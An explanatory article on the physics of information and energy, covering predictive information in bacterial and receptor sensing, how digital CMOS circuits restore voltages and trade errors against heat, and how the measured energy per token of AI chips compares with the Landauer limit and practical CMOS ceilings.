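Unlike the photoreceptor measurements, *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* separates predictive from nonpredictive information. It does so for a simple model of a receptor, the Hill molecule, which opens when n signalling molecules bind to it together and closes when they leave. A larger n makes the receptor behave more like a switch, almost always open above a certain concentration of signalling molecules and almost always closed below it. The concentration alternates between a low value and one four times higher, staying at each for a random time.

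With n = 2, nonpredictive information accounted for about a quarter of the power the receptor consumed. So, at least in theory, useless memory can account for a substantial part of the energy a sensor on this scale uses. As n increased, the receptor's predictive information levelled off while its power consumption kept rising roughly linearly, so an n of about 5 looked better than 10 or more.

The paper found the best n by assuming that a cell gains energy in proportion to how much the receptor predicts. When that reward was low enough, the best n dropped to zero, meaning that the receptor does not respond to the concentration.

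A supplement to the paper describes a more direct benefit of prediction, based on a classic argument about gambling. Suppose the environment has two states and a one-in-ten chance of switching each generation, and only organisms suited to the coming state survive to reproduce. Without information about the state, a population does best by preparing half its members for each, so half survive. If the organisms can sense the present state, the population does best by preparing 90% of its members for that state to continue. In the long run, the informed population grows by an extra factor of 2^0.531, or about 1.44, per generation, where 0.531 is the predictive information in bits. This advantage comes from surviving more often and would be the same if useless memory required no energy.

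### Bacteria looking for food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming up a chemical gradient. It swims in runs of about a second, then tumbles to face a random new direction, but it delays tumbling if the concentration is rising. It detects a rise by comparing the present concentration with a record of the last several seconds, which it keeps by attaching methyl groups to its receptors.

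Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, modelled this network to find how well it could predict the coming change in concentration with a limited number of molecules. The present rate of change is the best predictor of the coming change. To measure that rate instantly, the methyl record would have to update instantly, but it would then cancel the response before the rest of the network could register it. A slower record gives a stronger response, but one based on older information. For a fixed number of molecules, the network predicts best when it retains more information about the past than its predictions require.

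Tjalma and colleagues found a similar result for a simpler network that copies the current concentration. Faster copying wastes less information, but the fuel it needs grows without limit as the speed increases. Even with unlimited fuel, the network could predict better by averaging over a longer time, because averaging takes more measurements from the same proteins. In both networks, using resources efficiently meant keeping some nonpredictive information. One would expect the opposite if nonpredictive information accounted for most of the resource use.

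The real bacterium seems close to the best compromise in some conditions. With measured values of 5,000 receptor clusters, 5,000 messenger molecules and a methylation time of 10 seconds, the modelled network was near the optimum in shallow gradients, where the concentration changes by up to about 20% per millimetre. In steeper gradients, it gathered more information about the past than the optimal network but predicted less. The paper infers that evolution tuned the system for shallow gradients, though it did not test how the bacteria's survival depends on any of this.

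Whether prediction helps a cell also depends on what it predicts. In the simulations of *Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks* (2015), the amount of information a cell's signalling carried about the future concentration was unrelated to how well the cell climbed the gradient. A swimming bacterium benefits instead from predicting whether the concentration will rise or fall. A cell could therefore hold plenty of predictive information, as the 2012 theorem defines it, and still fail to find food.

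*E. coli* also misses most of the information available to it. The random arrival of molecules at a cell's surface limits how accurately the cell can sense a gradient. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) used single-cell measurements of signalling activity to show that a typical cell obtains orders of magnitude less information than this limit allows, because its internal signalling is noisy. A commentary, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), also lists slow responses and adaptation among the causes. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) estimates that the rate at which information reaches the cell is proportional to the concentration and to the square of the gradient's steepness, so halving the steepness cuts the rate to a quarter.

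These results can be reconciled with the model of Tjalma and colleagues, which compares the network with the best possible use of a fixed number of molecules. A cell with more molecules could average out more noise, but building them would take resources. The measurements do not show whether this is why the noise persists.

### Saving energy without the bound

By a rough calculation, the bound is likely to matter little to a bacterium. Suppose its chemotaxis network wasted one bit of nonpredictive information every second for an hour, about the time the cell might take to grow and divide. Under the bound, this would dissipate at least 2,500 kT. By the figures of Kempes and colleagues, joining the amino acids of one average protein takes about 25,000 kT, and a bacterium has a few million proteins. Eliminating the waste would save about one part in 30 million of the energy the cell uses to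 assemble its proteins. Even in very large bacterial populations, an advantage that small is close to the point where chance outweighs selection.

The cell still benefits from avoiding useless bits, because sending each one to its motors takes about 10,000 kT. Predictive and nonpredictive bits take the same energy to send, but selection can favour the predictive ones because only they help the cell find food. A cell can therefore evolve to save energy and predict well even if the 2012 bound accounts for less than a hundredth of one percent of the energy it uses on each bit. The bound is more likely to matter in machines such as ATP synthase, where a few kT make a difference.

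Most of the pressure visible in organisms is thus the biological counterpart of energy-cost pressure. Kempes and colleagues give about 5.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit operation for the best supercomputers of the time, and the blowfly figures work out to about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit carried. Carrying a bit is a different task from operating on one, but both figures are nearly 200 million times the Landauer limit. Being that far above the limit therefore does not seem enough to stop energy from shaping function, because it has not done so in flies.

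Cells and digital hardware differ in how energy use is tied to function. A photoreceptor needs open potassium channels to respond quickly, but these channels also let through ions that the cell must use ATP to pump back. Its speed and energy use therefore change together, and natural selection acts on both. The photoreceptors of slow-flying crane flies have low potassium conductance, so they respond slowly and need less energy. Niven and colleagues mention that biologists have offered the high energy use of a fast membrane as one explanation for this.

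## Theory: how digital circuits separate results from energy

A fly's photoreceptor carries its signal in the exact value of a voltage, so anything that shifts the voltage also changes the signal. Digital circuits also carry signals as voltages, but each logic gate corrects small errors in the voltage it receives. This correction takes energy, and it also keeps the result from depending on exactly how much energy the circuit uses.

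### Restoring a voltage

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* begins with a circuit that lacks this correction. A voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of each point in a picture, and the picture passes through a series of blocks that copy or invert it. Each block adds a small error. A voltage that is slightly too high is also a valid voltage for a slightly brighter point, so later blocks can't detect the error, and the errors build up.

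A digital circuit uses two symbols, 0 and 1, and assigns a range of voltages to each. The range for a gate's outputs is narrower than the range for its inputs. The difference, called the noise margin, is how far a voltage can drift on the wire between two gates and still count as the right symbol.

An exercise from TU Delft (2008) shows how this works using an inverter, or NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The inverter runs on 10 volts, far more than a modern chip, and the graph of its output against its input is made of straight lines joining the following points.

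| Input (volts) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (volts) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose inputs of up to 4 volts count as 0 and inputs of 6 volts or more count as 1. A valid 0 input then produces at least 8 volts, and a valid 1 input produces at most 2 volts, so both noise margins are 2 volts.

If a 1 arrives at 9 volts instead of 10, the first inverter outputs 0.5 volts instead of 0, and a second inverter turns this into 9.75 volts. The error has shrunk from 1 volt to 0.25 volts, and two more inverters reduce it to about 0.06. If each inverter instead subtracted its input from 10 volts, the outputs would be 1 volt and then 9 volts, and the error would stay at 1 volt through any number of stages.

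A chain of inverters usually restores even an invalid voltage to a valid one. An input of 5.5 volts becomes 3.5, 8.25, 0.875 and finally 9.56 volts over four inverters. Only an input of exactly 5 volts stays unchanged, and even the slightest noise pushes it towards a high or low voltage.

Between 4 and 6 volts, the output changes three times as much as the input, a ratio engineers call gain. Elsewhere the gain is one half, which shrinks the errors. Any gate with noise margins needs a gain above 1 somewhere, because its outputs for 0 and 1 must be further apart than the inputs it distinguishes. The gain must be below 1 elsewhere to keep the output within the same range as the input. Li (2025) explains in *Regenerative Property* that restoration lets designers connect gates in any feed-forward arrangement and still tolerate noise and voltage drops.

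### What the energy does

Resistors and capacitors cannot restore a signal on their own. MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023) explains intuitively that cancelling noise takes components that add energy. In CMOS, the standard chip technology, an inverter has two transistors that act as switches. A low input turns on the transistor between the output and the power supply, and a high input turns on the one between the output and ground. The input only selects the connection, and the supply provides the output's energy, so a weak 1 and a strong 1 give nearly the same 0.

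The output wire and the gates it feeds have a capacitance C, which is the charge they hold per volt. Raising them from 0 to the supply voltage V takes CV² of energy from the supply. Half of this energy turns into heat while they charge, and the other half turns into heat when the output returns to 0. The total depends on the capacitance, the voltage and how often the wire switches, but not on what the bit represents.

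Restoration also discards physical detail. In the TU Delft example, two inverters map inputs between 9 and 10 volts to outputs between 9.75 and 10 volts. The output range is a quarter as wide, so the circuit loses two bits of detail about the original voltage once a new signal replaces it. By Landauer's principle, losing two unpredictable bits releases at least 1.4 kT of heat. But charging the wires takes far more energy, because the signals must be much larger than the noise.

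### Errors near the thermal voltage

The random motion of electrons makes every voltage fluctuate. The natural unit for comparing a supply voltage with this noise is the thermal voltage, kT divided by the electron's charge, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation* lists several physical foundations of digital computing, including voltages that are huge compared with the noise.

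*Principles of Low Dissipation Computing from a Stochastic Circuit Model* (Gao and Limmer, 2021) simulates CMOS gates without that advantage. In its model, each transistor has a single energy level that holds at most one electron. Electrons hop at random between the transistors, the supply, the ground and the output. A hop that raises the energy by ΔE occurs at e^(−ΔE/kT) times the rate of the reverse hop, which keeps the model consistent with thermodynamics. An output counts as correct only if it differs from its ideal value by at most 2% of the supply voltage.

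With a supply of 5 thermal voltages, an inverter with an input of 0 failed this test 36% of the time. At high voltages, the error rate falls roughly as

e^(−C(0.02V)²/2kT),

so doubling the voltage quadruples the exponent. At 40 thermal voltages, which is comparable to current technology, the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. The heat from charging the output, about CV²/2, works out to 2,500 kT at 5 thermal voltages and 160,000 kT at 40. Using 64 times as much energy therefore makes errors at least three billion times rarer.

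Restoration still works at 5 thermal voltages, but less well. In a chain of inverters, the error rate rose over the first few gates and then levelled off. The voltages settled at two alternating values that did not depend on the exact input. Memory also needs a minimum voltage. Two NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, can store a bit if each feeds the other. The pair had two stable states at 5 thermal voltages, but only one at 3, so it could not store a bit there.

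The largest circuit in the study had 28 gates and more than 100 transistors. It took six clock cycles to compute whether the number of 1s in a row of 12 bits was odd or even. At 8 thermal voltages, slowing the clock reduced errors until each cycle lasted about three times a single gate's delay. Gao and Limmer considered two gate delays the best compromise, because a slower clock mostly added heat from leaking current.

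Their inverter also took exponentially longer to switch as the voltage rose, but this may result from the simplified transistors. In *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate*, Yoshino and Tokura (2023) used transistors whose current grows exponentially with the voltage that controls them, which should make switching faster.

Yoshino and Tokura simulated a NAND gate with a supply of 10 thermal voltages and counted an output as correct if it was on the right side of the midpoint. Once the gate had settled, it was wrong less than 0.4% of the time for every pair of inputs. That is far below the 36% Gao and Limmer found, but Yoshino and Tokura used twice the supply voltage and a much looser test.

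They also simulated 100,000 runs for each pair of inputs, starting when the power came on, and used them to calculate two parts of the heat. One comes from the change in the output bit's entropy, and the other from the difference between the bit's starting probabilities and the ones it settles into.

| Inputs | Correct output | Wrong at the end of the run | The two parts of the heat combined (joules) |
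|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2.0% | 4.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1.1% | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The output started at 1 about 85% of the time, and only the inputs 1, 1 required it to flip, which explains the much larger figure. More reliable operations did not always release more of this heat. The inputs 0, 1 produced about 200 times fewer errors and slightly less heat than 1, 0. The trade-off between error and energy therefore holds when an engineer changes the voltage of a particular circuit, but not necessarily between different operations.

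### How close circuits come to the bounds

Helms, Chen and Limmer (2024), in *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation*, used Gao and Limmer's model to compare circuits with general limits from physics. One limit concerns the timing of a gate:

(mean switching time)² / variance ≤ heat / 2kT.

If a gate's switching time has a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the gate must dissipate at least 200 kT. The simulated inverter dissipated more than its minimum at every voltage tested, so a better design could in theory reach the same precision with less heat.

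They also simulated a memory cell made of two inverters. Its average time before a random flip rose from about 100 nanoseconds at 2 thermal voltages to 20 milliseconds at 5. But a clock made from a ring of three inverters kept a regular rhythm for about 3.5 cycles at 7 thermal voltages and for only half a cycle above 10.

Joining cells together is another way to protect a bit. In *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how long a bit lasts when one, three, five or seven cells store it jointly. They used supply voltages between 57 and 72 millivolts, not far above the 36 millivolts that even an ideal inverter needs. The logarithm of the average time between flips grew in proportion to the square of the voltage, but less than linearly with the number of cells. Heat grew linearly with both, so raising the voltage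 was a more efficient way to make the bit last than adding cells. Longer chains probably help less because a flip can start in one place and then spread with little further resistance.

Conventional chips run on 0.7 to 1 volt, at least about ten times the highest voltage in that study. If the square law holds at those voltages, the exponent is at least 90 times larger, and thermal noise would practically never flip a bit. But the model covers only the noise of individual electron hops. It leaves out electrons caught in defects, for example, and working chips have faults with other causes.

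A more general result links error to energy without modelling any particular transistor. Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, studied machines whose driving signal looks the same forwards and backwards, as a microprocessor's clock signal does. If ε is the probability of an error, such a machine must dissipate at least

kT ln(1/ε)

on any step that would not restore the original state if repeated. Erasing a 1 to 0 is such a step, because erasing again does not bring back the 1. A NOT gate is exempt, because two NOTs cancel out. The minimum is 23 kT for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and 46 kT for 10⁻²⁰, so squaring the error rate only doubles it. It depends on the logical steps and their reliability. A network that forecasts the weather and one with random weights have the same minimum if they carry out the same steps equally reliably.

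### The claim as a conditional independence

Let L stand for everything that specifies the computation: the program, the weights, the input and any random seed, which is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Let Y be the output and E the energy spent in joules. The screening-off claim is then

P(Y | L, E) = P(Y | L).

In terms of information, I(Y;E | L) = 0. A digital machine that never makes errors automatically satisfies this condition, because L alone determines Y.

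L must be complete. If the program reads a clock or a temperature sensor, the reading is part of the input. L must also specify the order of arithmetic, because rounding can make a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms, and a parallel chip might otherwise add numbers in whatever order they become available.

For example, knowing L matters in Yoshino and Tokura's simulation. Unusually high heat suggests that the output is 0, but anyone who knows that both inputs are 1 already expects a 0.

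Real machines make errors, so the independence is only approximate. If a run gives the wrong output with probability ε and there are N possible outputs, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

I(Y;E | L) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(N − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Suppose a language model chooses among 100,000 possible words and a hardware error changes its choice once in 10¹² runs. The energy can then carry at most 6 × 10⁻¹¹ bits about the word, on average. A rare run in which the voltage collapsed could still be an exception.

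Such reliability requires energy. Choosing one word might take 10¹⁶ gate operations in a network with a trillion weights. If any single error could change the word, each operation would need an error rate of about 10⁻²⁸. The formula of Riechers and colleagues then gives a minimum energy of about 64 kT for each step that does not undo itself, roughly 93 times the Landauer limit.

Training is also a program, so the claim implies that the final weights do not depend on the joules spent, given the data, the starting weights and the seed. This is harder to guarantee exactly for training, because it takes far more operations and a single flipped bit can affect every later update. Two runs that end with different weights could still have learned nearly the same function. The claim also takes L as given, so it does not cover pressure from energy costs, which acts by changing L.

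A gate's results and energy use are no longer independent when it operates near the thermal voltage. Suppose a gate spends half its time at a voltage where it is wrong 10% of the time and half at a higher voltage where it is wrong 0.01% of the time. Someone who knew the gate's inputs but not its voltage could learn up to about 0.05 bits about each output by measuring its energy use. Some experimental computers deliberately operate near the thermal voltage.

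Training on such hardware could respond to energy use, because functions that tolerate more errors could run at a lower voltage. But this would favour networks that tolerate errors, perhaps by storing the same information several times, and not necessarily networks that model the world better.

### Whether selection would produce restoration

Engineers designed restoration deliberately, but a selection process that rewards only correct outputs might also produce it. In the forum post *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, John Wentworth imagines a training process that designs two electronic components in series. Together they must turn a rough 0 into a clean 0 and a rough 1 into a clean 1, as a signal buffer does. Training depends only on the final output, so the voltages between the components can represent 0 and 1 by any convention. For example, very low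 and very high voltages could both stand for 0, and middling ones for 1.

For any convention, each component can have any internal parameters that satisfy it, whatever the other component does, so the number of working designs is the number for the first component multiplied by the number for the second. The post predicts that training will tend to end with a convention that allows close to the largest number of working designs.

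A small calculation shows what this could mean. Suppose every wire has ten possible voltage levels, and a component is any table that assigns an output level to each input level. Four levels at the input count as 0 and four as 1, while the final output must be on one of two levels for each symbol. If the convention between the components gives a levels to each symbol, the number of working designs is proportional to

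a⁸ / 5²ᵃ.

The first component can send each of the eight valid input levels to any of a levels, which gives a⁸. The second can send each of the 2a levels between the components to only two of its ten output levels, which divides the count by five for each of the 2a levels. This calculation, which does not involve energy, gives 0.04 for one level per symbol, 0.41 for two, 0.42 for three, 0.17 for four and 0.04 for five. The most common designs therefore use three levels per symbol, so they tolerate some variation in each symbol and leave four levels unused, much as a real gate has a gap between its valid inputs.

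The count does not require the levels for one symbol to be next to each other. Noise between the components would favour adjacent levels, because a small disturbance would then usually leave the symbol unchanged. So selection for correct outputs in a noisy circuit could plausibly produce something like a digital interface. That interface would help shield the outputs from small changes in energy.

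One commenter on the post objects that real training tasks leave very little spare capacity, because a network can nearly always use more parameters to reduce its loss a little further. The drive to reduce loss could also work against restoration. A wire can carry N bits if the circuit can distinguish 2ᴺ voltages on it, but a digital wire carries only one bit. Where noise is low and extra information reduces the loss, training might use voltages between the two digital levels. The post reports no experiment that would settle this. Evolution has produced both kinds of signal. Nerve fibres regenerate their impulses at full size along their length, while a fly's photoreceptors use graded voltages.

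## Measured energy use of AI chips compared with the physical limits

Restoring voltages makes a chip's results independent of its exact energy use, but does not determine how much energy the chip uses. The second premise of the argument is that digital chips use far more energy than the physical limits require. Current AI chips use tens of millions to billions of times the Landauer limit, depending on what one counts. Their energy use is much closer to the lowest that engineers could achieve with the same kind of circuit, perhaps within a factor of 100 or 200.

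### Energy per operation

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple operations at once. The H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 0.7 picojoules (7 × 10⁻¹³ joules).

Much of that energy is used for things other than arithmetic, such as moving data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and reading one bit from main memory, which is on separate chips, takes about 5. Reading that bit can therefore take over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

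Switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit. Reading a bit from main memory takes 1.7 billion times the limit.

### Energy per token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on the H100 and its successor, the B200. On a B200, Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 joules when it reasoned through graduate-level science questions. A model with 235 billion weights, only 22 billion of which are used for any one token, used about 0.4 joules per token. These figures cover only the GPUs, which account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power.

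Energy per token depends heavily on how busy the chip is. A GPU draws some power even when idle, and it can read a weight from memory once and use it for every request in a batch. Larger batches reduced the energy per token by a factor of three to five in some of these tests.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the energy of a batch with a simple formula:

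energy = fixed energy + number of steps × energy per step.

One test ran a model with a billion weights on an H200, a variant of the H100, with 16 requests at once and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. In each step, the model added one token to every reply in the batch. When the replies were lengthened from 10 to 512 tokens, the average energy per generated token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, although the total rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules. The two totals imply a fixed energy of about 1,100 joules, which includes the energy used to read the prompts, and about 0.59 joules for each further token.

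That is nearly four times what the 32-billion-weight model used per token in conversation. The chips and software differed, but much of the gap probably arose because Chung and colleagues ran 512 conversations at once. The prompts in the smaller model's test were random, unpredictable tokens, and the energy formula has no term for the content of a text.

Energy per token can grow more slowly than model size. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights within one family of models raised the energy per token only 7.3 times. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) instead assumes that energy grows in proportion to size, and estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion weights. *Position* (2026) collects figures from several sources for models with about 65 billion weights on H100s. A standard setup used about 3.5 joules per token. Storing numbers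 in 4 bits reduced this to about 1.2 joules, and compressing the model's memory of its context and using a larger batch reduced it to about 1.1.

### A Landauer benchmark for one token

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, estimates what the same work would take at the Landauer limit. A network performs about two operations per active weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. If every operation erases 16 bits, the minimum for N active weights is

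2 × N × 16 × kT ln 2.

For 65 billion weights, this is 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules, which Tkachenko rounds to 10⁻⁸ and compares with about 1 joule on current hardware. The figures in the paper's table differ by eight orders of magnitude, but the text gives the gap as seven.

At its peak speed, an H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, about 15 million times the benchmark of 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A chip generating text usually runs well below its peak speed because it spends much of its time and energy fetching data. Applying the same formula to the measured figures gives the following ratios.

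| Weights and conditions | Energy per token (joules) | Landauer benchmark (joules) | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, H200, each further token | 0.59 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁹ | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| 32 billion, B200, conversation | 0.151 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁷ | Chung and colleagues |
| 32 billion, B200, science questions | 0.312 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁸ | Chung and colleagues |
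| 235 billion (22 billion active), B200 | 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁸ | Chung and colleagues |
| 65 billion, H100, standard setup | 3.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁸ | *Position* |
| 65 billion, H100, compressed context memory | 1.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁸ | *Position* |

The weakest part of the benchmark is its assumption that each operation erases 16 bits, because a multiplier circuit also overwrites many intermediate bits. By the rough scaling Ho and colleagues use, a 16-bit multiplier has about 4,800 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during an operation. If each switch erased an unpredictable bit, the benchmark would be 30 times higher. A model with 65 billion weights that used 1 joule per token would then use 6 million times the benchmark energy instead of 170 million times.

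### Speed and reliability

No fast chip could run at the Landauer limit, since reaching it takes infinitely slow erasure. Klinger and Rotskoff (2025), in *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations*, calculated the least work for an operation that must finish in a time τ. In suitable units, the work is at least

kT D + W²/τ.

The first term is the minimum work for a very slow operation, which is kT ln 2 for erasing a random bit and 0.82 kT for a NAND gate with random inputs. In the second term, W measures how far the physical state has to move, and halving the time doubles the term. Greater accuracy also takes more work. Erasing two independent bits jointly takes at least as much work as erasing them one at a time.

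Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, attributes AI's high power use partly to this kind of limit. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for every fast and reliable bit flip, and digital computers rely on enormous numbers of them, whereas the brain uses slow and unreliable steps. But this minimum explains little of the energy that present chips use. By the formula in the previous section, an error rate of 10⁻²⁸ requires about 64 kT per step. The most efficient gate in the range given earlier uses about 24,000 kT, so the minimum for reliability is under 0.3% of its energy. The minimum for speed depends on the details of the device. Ganguli may still be right that digital design causes the high power use, but most of it would come from engineering rather than thermodynamic limits.

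### A practical ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient CMOS could become if it went on wasting the energy of each signal, as ordinary chips do. In their model, the energy of an operation is

N × (Q + C L V²),

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy of each switch, and C L V² is the energy for charging the attached wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L its length and V the voltage.

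The estimate uses a range for each quantity. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch at a time. Control circuits add to this, so N, the number of transistors that switch, runs from 30 to 3,000. Q, the energy to switch one transistor, runs from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a reliable bit needs an energy barrier well above the thermal noise. Wires are between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, and voltages are between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. With the middle value of each range, a transistor and its wire each use about 60 times the Landauer limit, so shrinking the transistors would not be enough without also improving the wires.

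Drawing random values from these ranges gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much circuitry, so the ceiling for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the room for improvement could plausibly range from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

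Chips have since moved a little closer to the efficiency ceiling. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 on language models at matched response speeds, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35%, though individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. If the median saving applied to each operation, the ceiling would be about 130 times the B200's efficiency. GPUs have doubled their efficiency roughly every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would take about 19 years to reach the ceiling.

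AI chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, but they are much closer to what irreversible CMOS can reach. The H100's energy use at peak speed is 15 million times the Landauer limit. Engineers could perhaps reduce this by a factor of 200 without changing the kind of circuit. The remaining factor of about 75,000 would persist because an operation needs many switches and each switch needs far more than kT ln 2. This limit on CMOS efficiency, like the energy needed to charge a wire, does not depend on whether the result is useful.

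### The dispute over a higher floor

Jacob Cannell's forum post *Brain Efficiency* argues that the physical minimum energy for computation is well above the Landauer limit. The post is about the brain, which Cannell considers close to the physical limits on computation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's energy use was about a million times above those limits. Cannell's argument also applies to chips.

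Reliability accounts for part of the gap between measured energy use and the Landauer limit. If the wrong state of a bit has an energy E above the right one, heat will put the bit in the wrong state with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts, the bit is little more reliable than a coin toss. At 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the error rate is around 10⁻¹⁷. Reliable computing would need about 50 times the Landauer limit for each bit.

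The forum user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a bit can have this much energy without turning all of it into heat. A machine could recover part of the energy when it erases the bit, and would have to dissipate only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit was. Cannell answered that conventional computers dissipate all of it, and that the claim had always applied only to them. When another commenter objected to the wording, Cannell agreed that "limits for conventional computation" would be more accurate.

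The theorem of Riechers and colleagues helps to settle this part of the dispute. It gives a minimum of kT ln(1/ε) for an error rate ε, which is Cannell's formula rearranged. Cannell's floor is therefore sound for a broad class of clocked machines, but it is not a limit on all possible computers. The figure of 1 electronvolt is also near the middle of the range Ho and colleagues use for a transistor.

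The other part of Cannell's argument treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which dissipates the energy of a bit as the signal passes. This gives a minimum of 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) or more per bit per millimetre, which is close to what wires on real chips use. DaemonicSigil objected that moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy used to set it moving.

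*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome of a public contest to check Cannell's claims and includes a more practical counterexample from a user called spxtr. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz loses about nine tenths of it as heat. It could still carry about 160 billion bits per second, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The cable is far too thick for a chip, but if that minimum were a law of physics, it would apply to the cable too.

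Another contestant, the physicist Steven Byrnes, disputed the tile model directly. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The wire's parts never hold different bits, so no stretch of wire has to erase an old bit to copy a new one.

Real wires use so much energy mainly because they share a voltage with the transistors. A transistor at room temperature needs about half a volt to switch cleanly, while a signal of under a millivolt could be distinguished from the noise on a wire. The energy grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly half a million times more energy than they would at the lower voltage. Some known switches could in principle work at much lower voltages, but nobody has yet made them practical for commercial chips.

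The organiser, a self-described layman, gave prizes to four critics and became much more sceptical of Cannell's view, concluding that the tile model was probably invalid. One of the winners was Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS estimate. That estimate includes large energies for both reliability and wires, so critics could disagree with Cannell without believing that ordinary chips could get close to kT ln 2.

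### Reversible computing

Both the CMOS ceiling and Cannell's floor assume that a chip dissipates the energy of its signals. That assumption doesn't apply to reversible computing, which the engineer Michael Frank describes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) as a combination of logically reversible operations and hardware that dissipates extremely little energy.

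A logically reversible operation keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. For example, a circuit can replace two bits a and b with a and "a XOR b", which is 1 when the bits differ. Applying the operation again restores b. The hardware must also avoid the sudden jumps in voltage that make an ordinary gate lose CV² per cycle. If the supply instead rises slowly over a time T, the loss from charging is about

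CV² × RC/T,

where R is the resistance and C here is the wire's total capacitance. Taking 100 times as long as the natural charging time, RC, reduces the loss to 1% of CV². The circuit can then draw the charge back out, but only if it still has the information to tell which wires are charged. This is why low-loss hardware needs reversible logic.

Such a machine could use less energy per operation than Tkachenko's digital benchmark, because it would not erase 16 bits each time. It could even clear its intermediate results by running the calculation backwards, so useless memory need not cost kT ln 2 per bit either. The machine would have to pay the Landauer price only for information it actually discarded. (Analog networks avoid the digital benchmark in a different way, by not storing their intermediate results as bits.)

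Reversible chips remain a distant prospect. Ho and colleagues note that designers would have to rework circuits substantially to control the timing of signals, and Cannell wrote in 2023 that almost nobody was working on the idea. If engineers built reversible chips, the second premise of the argument could become false, but the third and fourth would still hold.

### The price of remembering a conversation

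A language model's memory of its context shows how the two kinds of cost compare for stored information. For each token it has read, a typical model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. It consults them whenever it writes a new token. Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, and 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of width 128 in each layer, with 16 bits per number. Each token of context takes up

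2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 16 ≈ 2.6 million bits.

Erasing these bits at the Landauer limit would take 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. For a context of 10,000 tokens, the total is 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and the model has to use this energy only once, when it clears the memory.

Using the memory takes far more energy. To write each new token, the chip reads the whole context, about 26 billion bits. At 5 picojoules per bit, that takes 0.13 joules, comparable to the total energy the 32-billion-weight model in the table used per token in conversation. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 130 joules for reading alone. Reading a bit once takes 1.7 billion times the energy of erasing it at the limit, and reading it 1,000 times over the whole reply takes about 1.7 trillion times as much.

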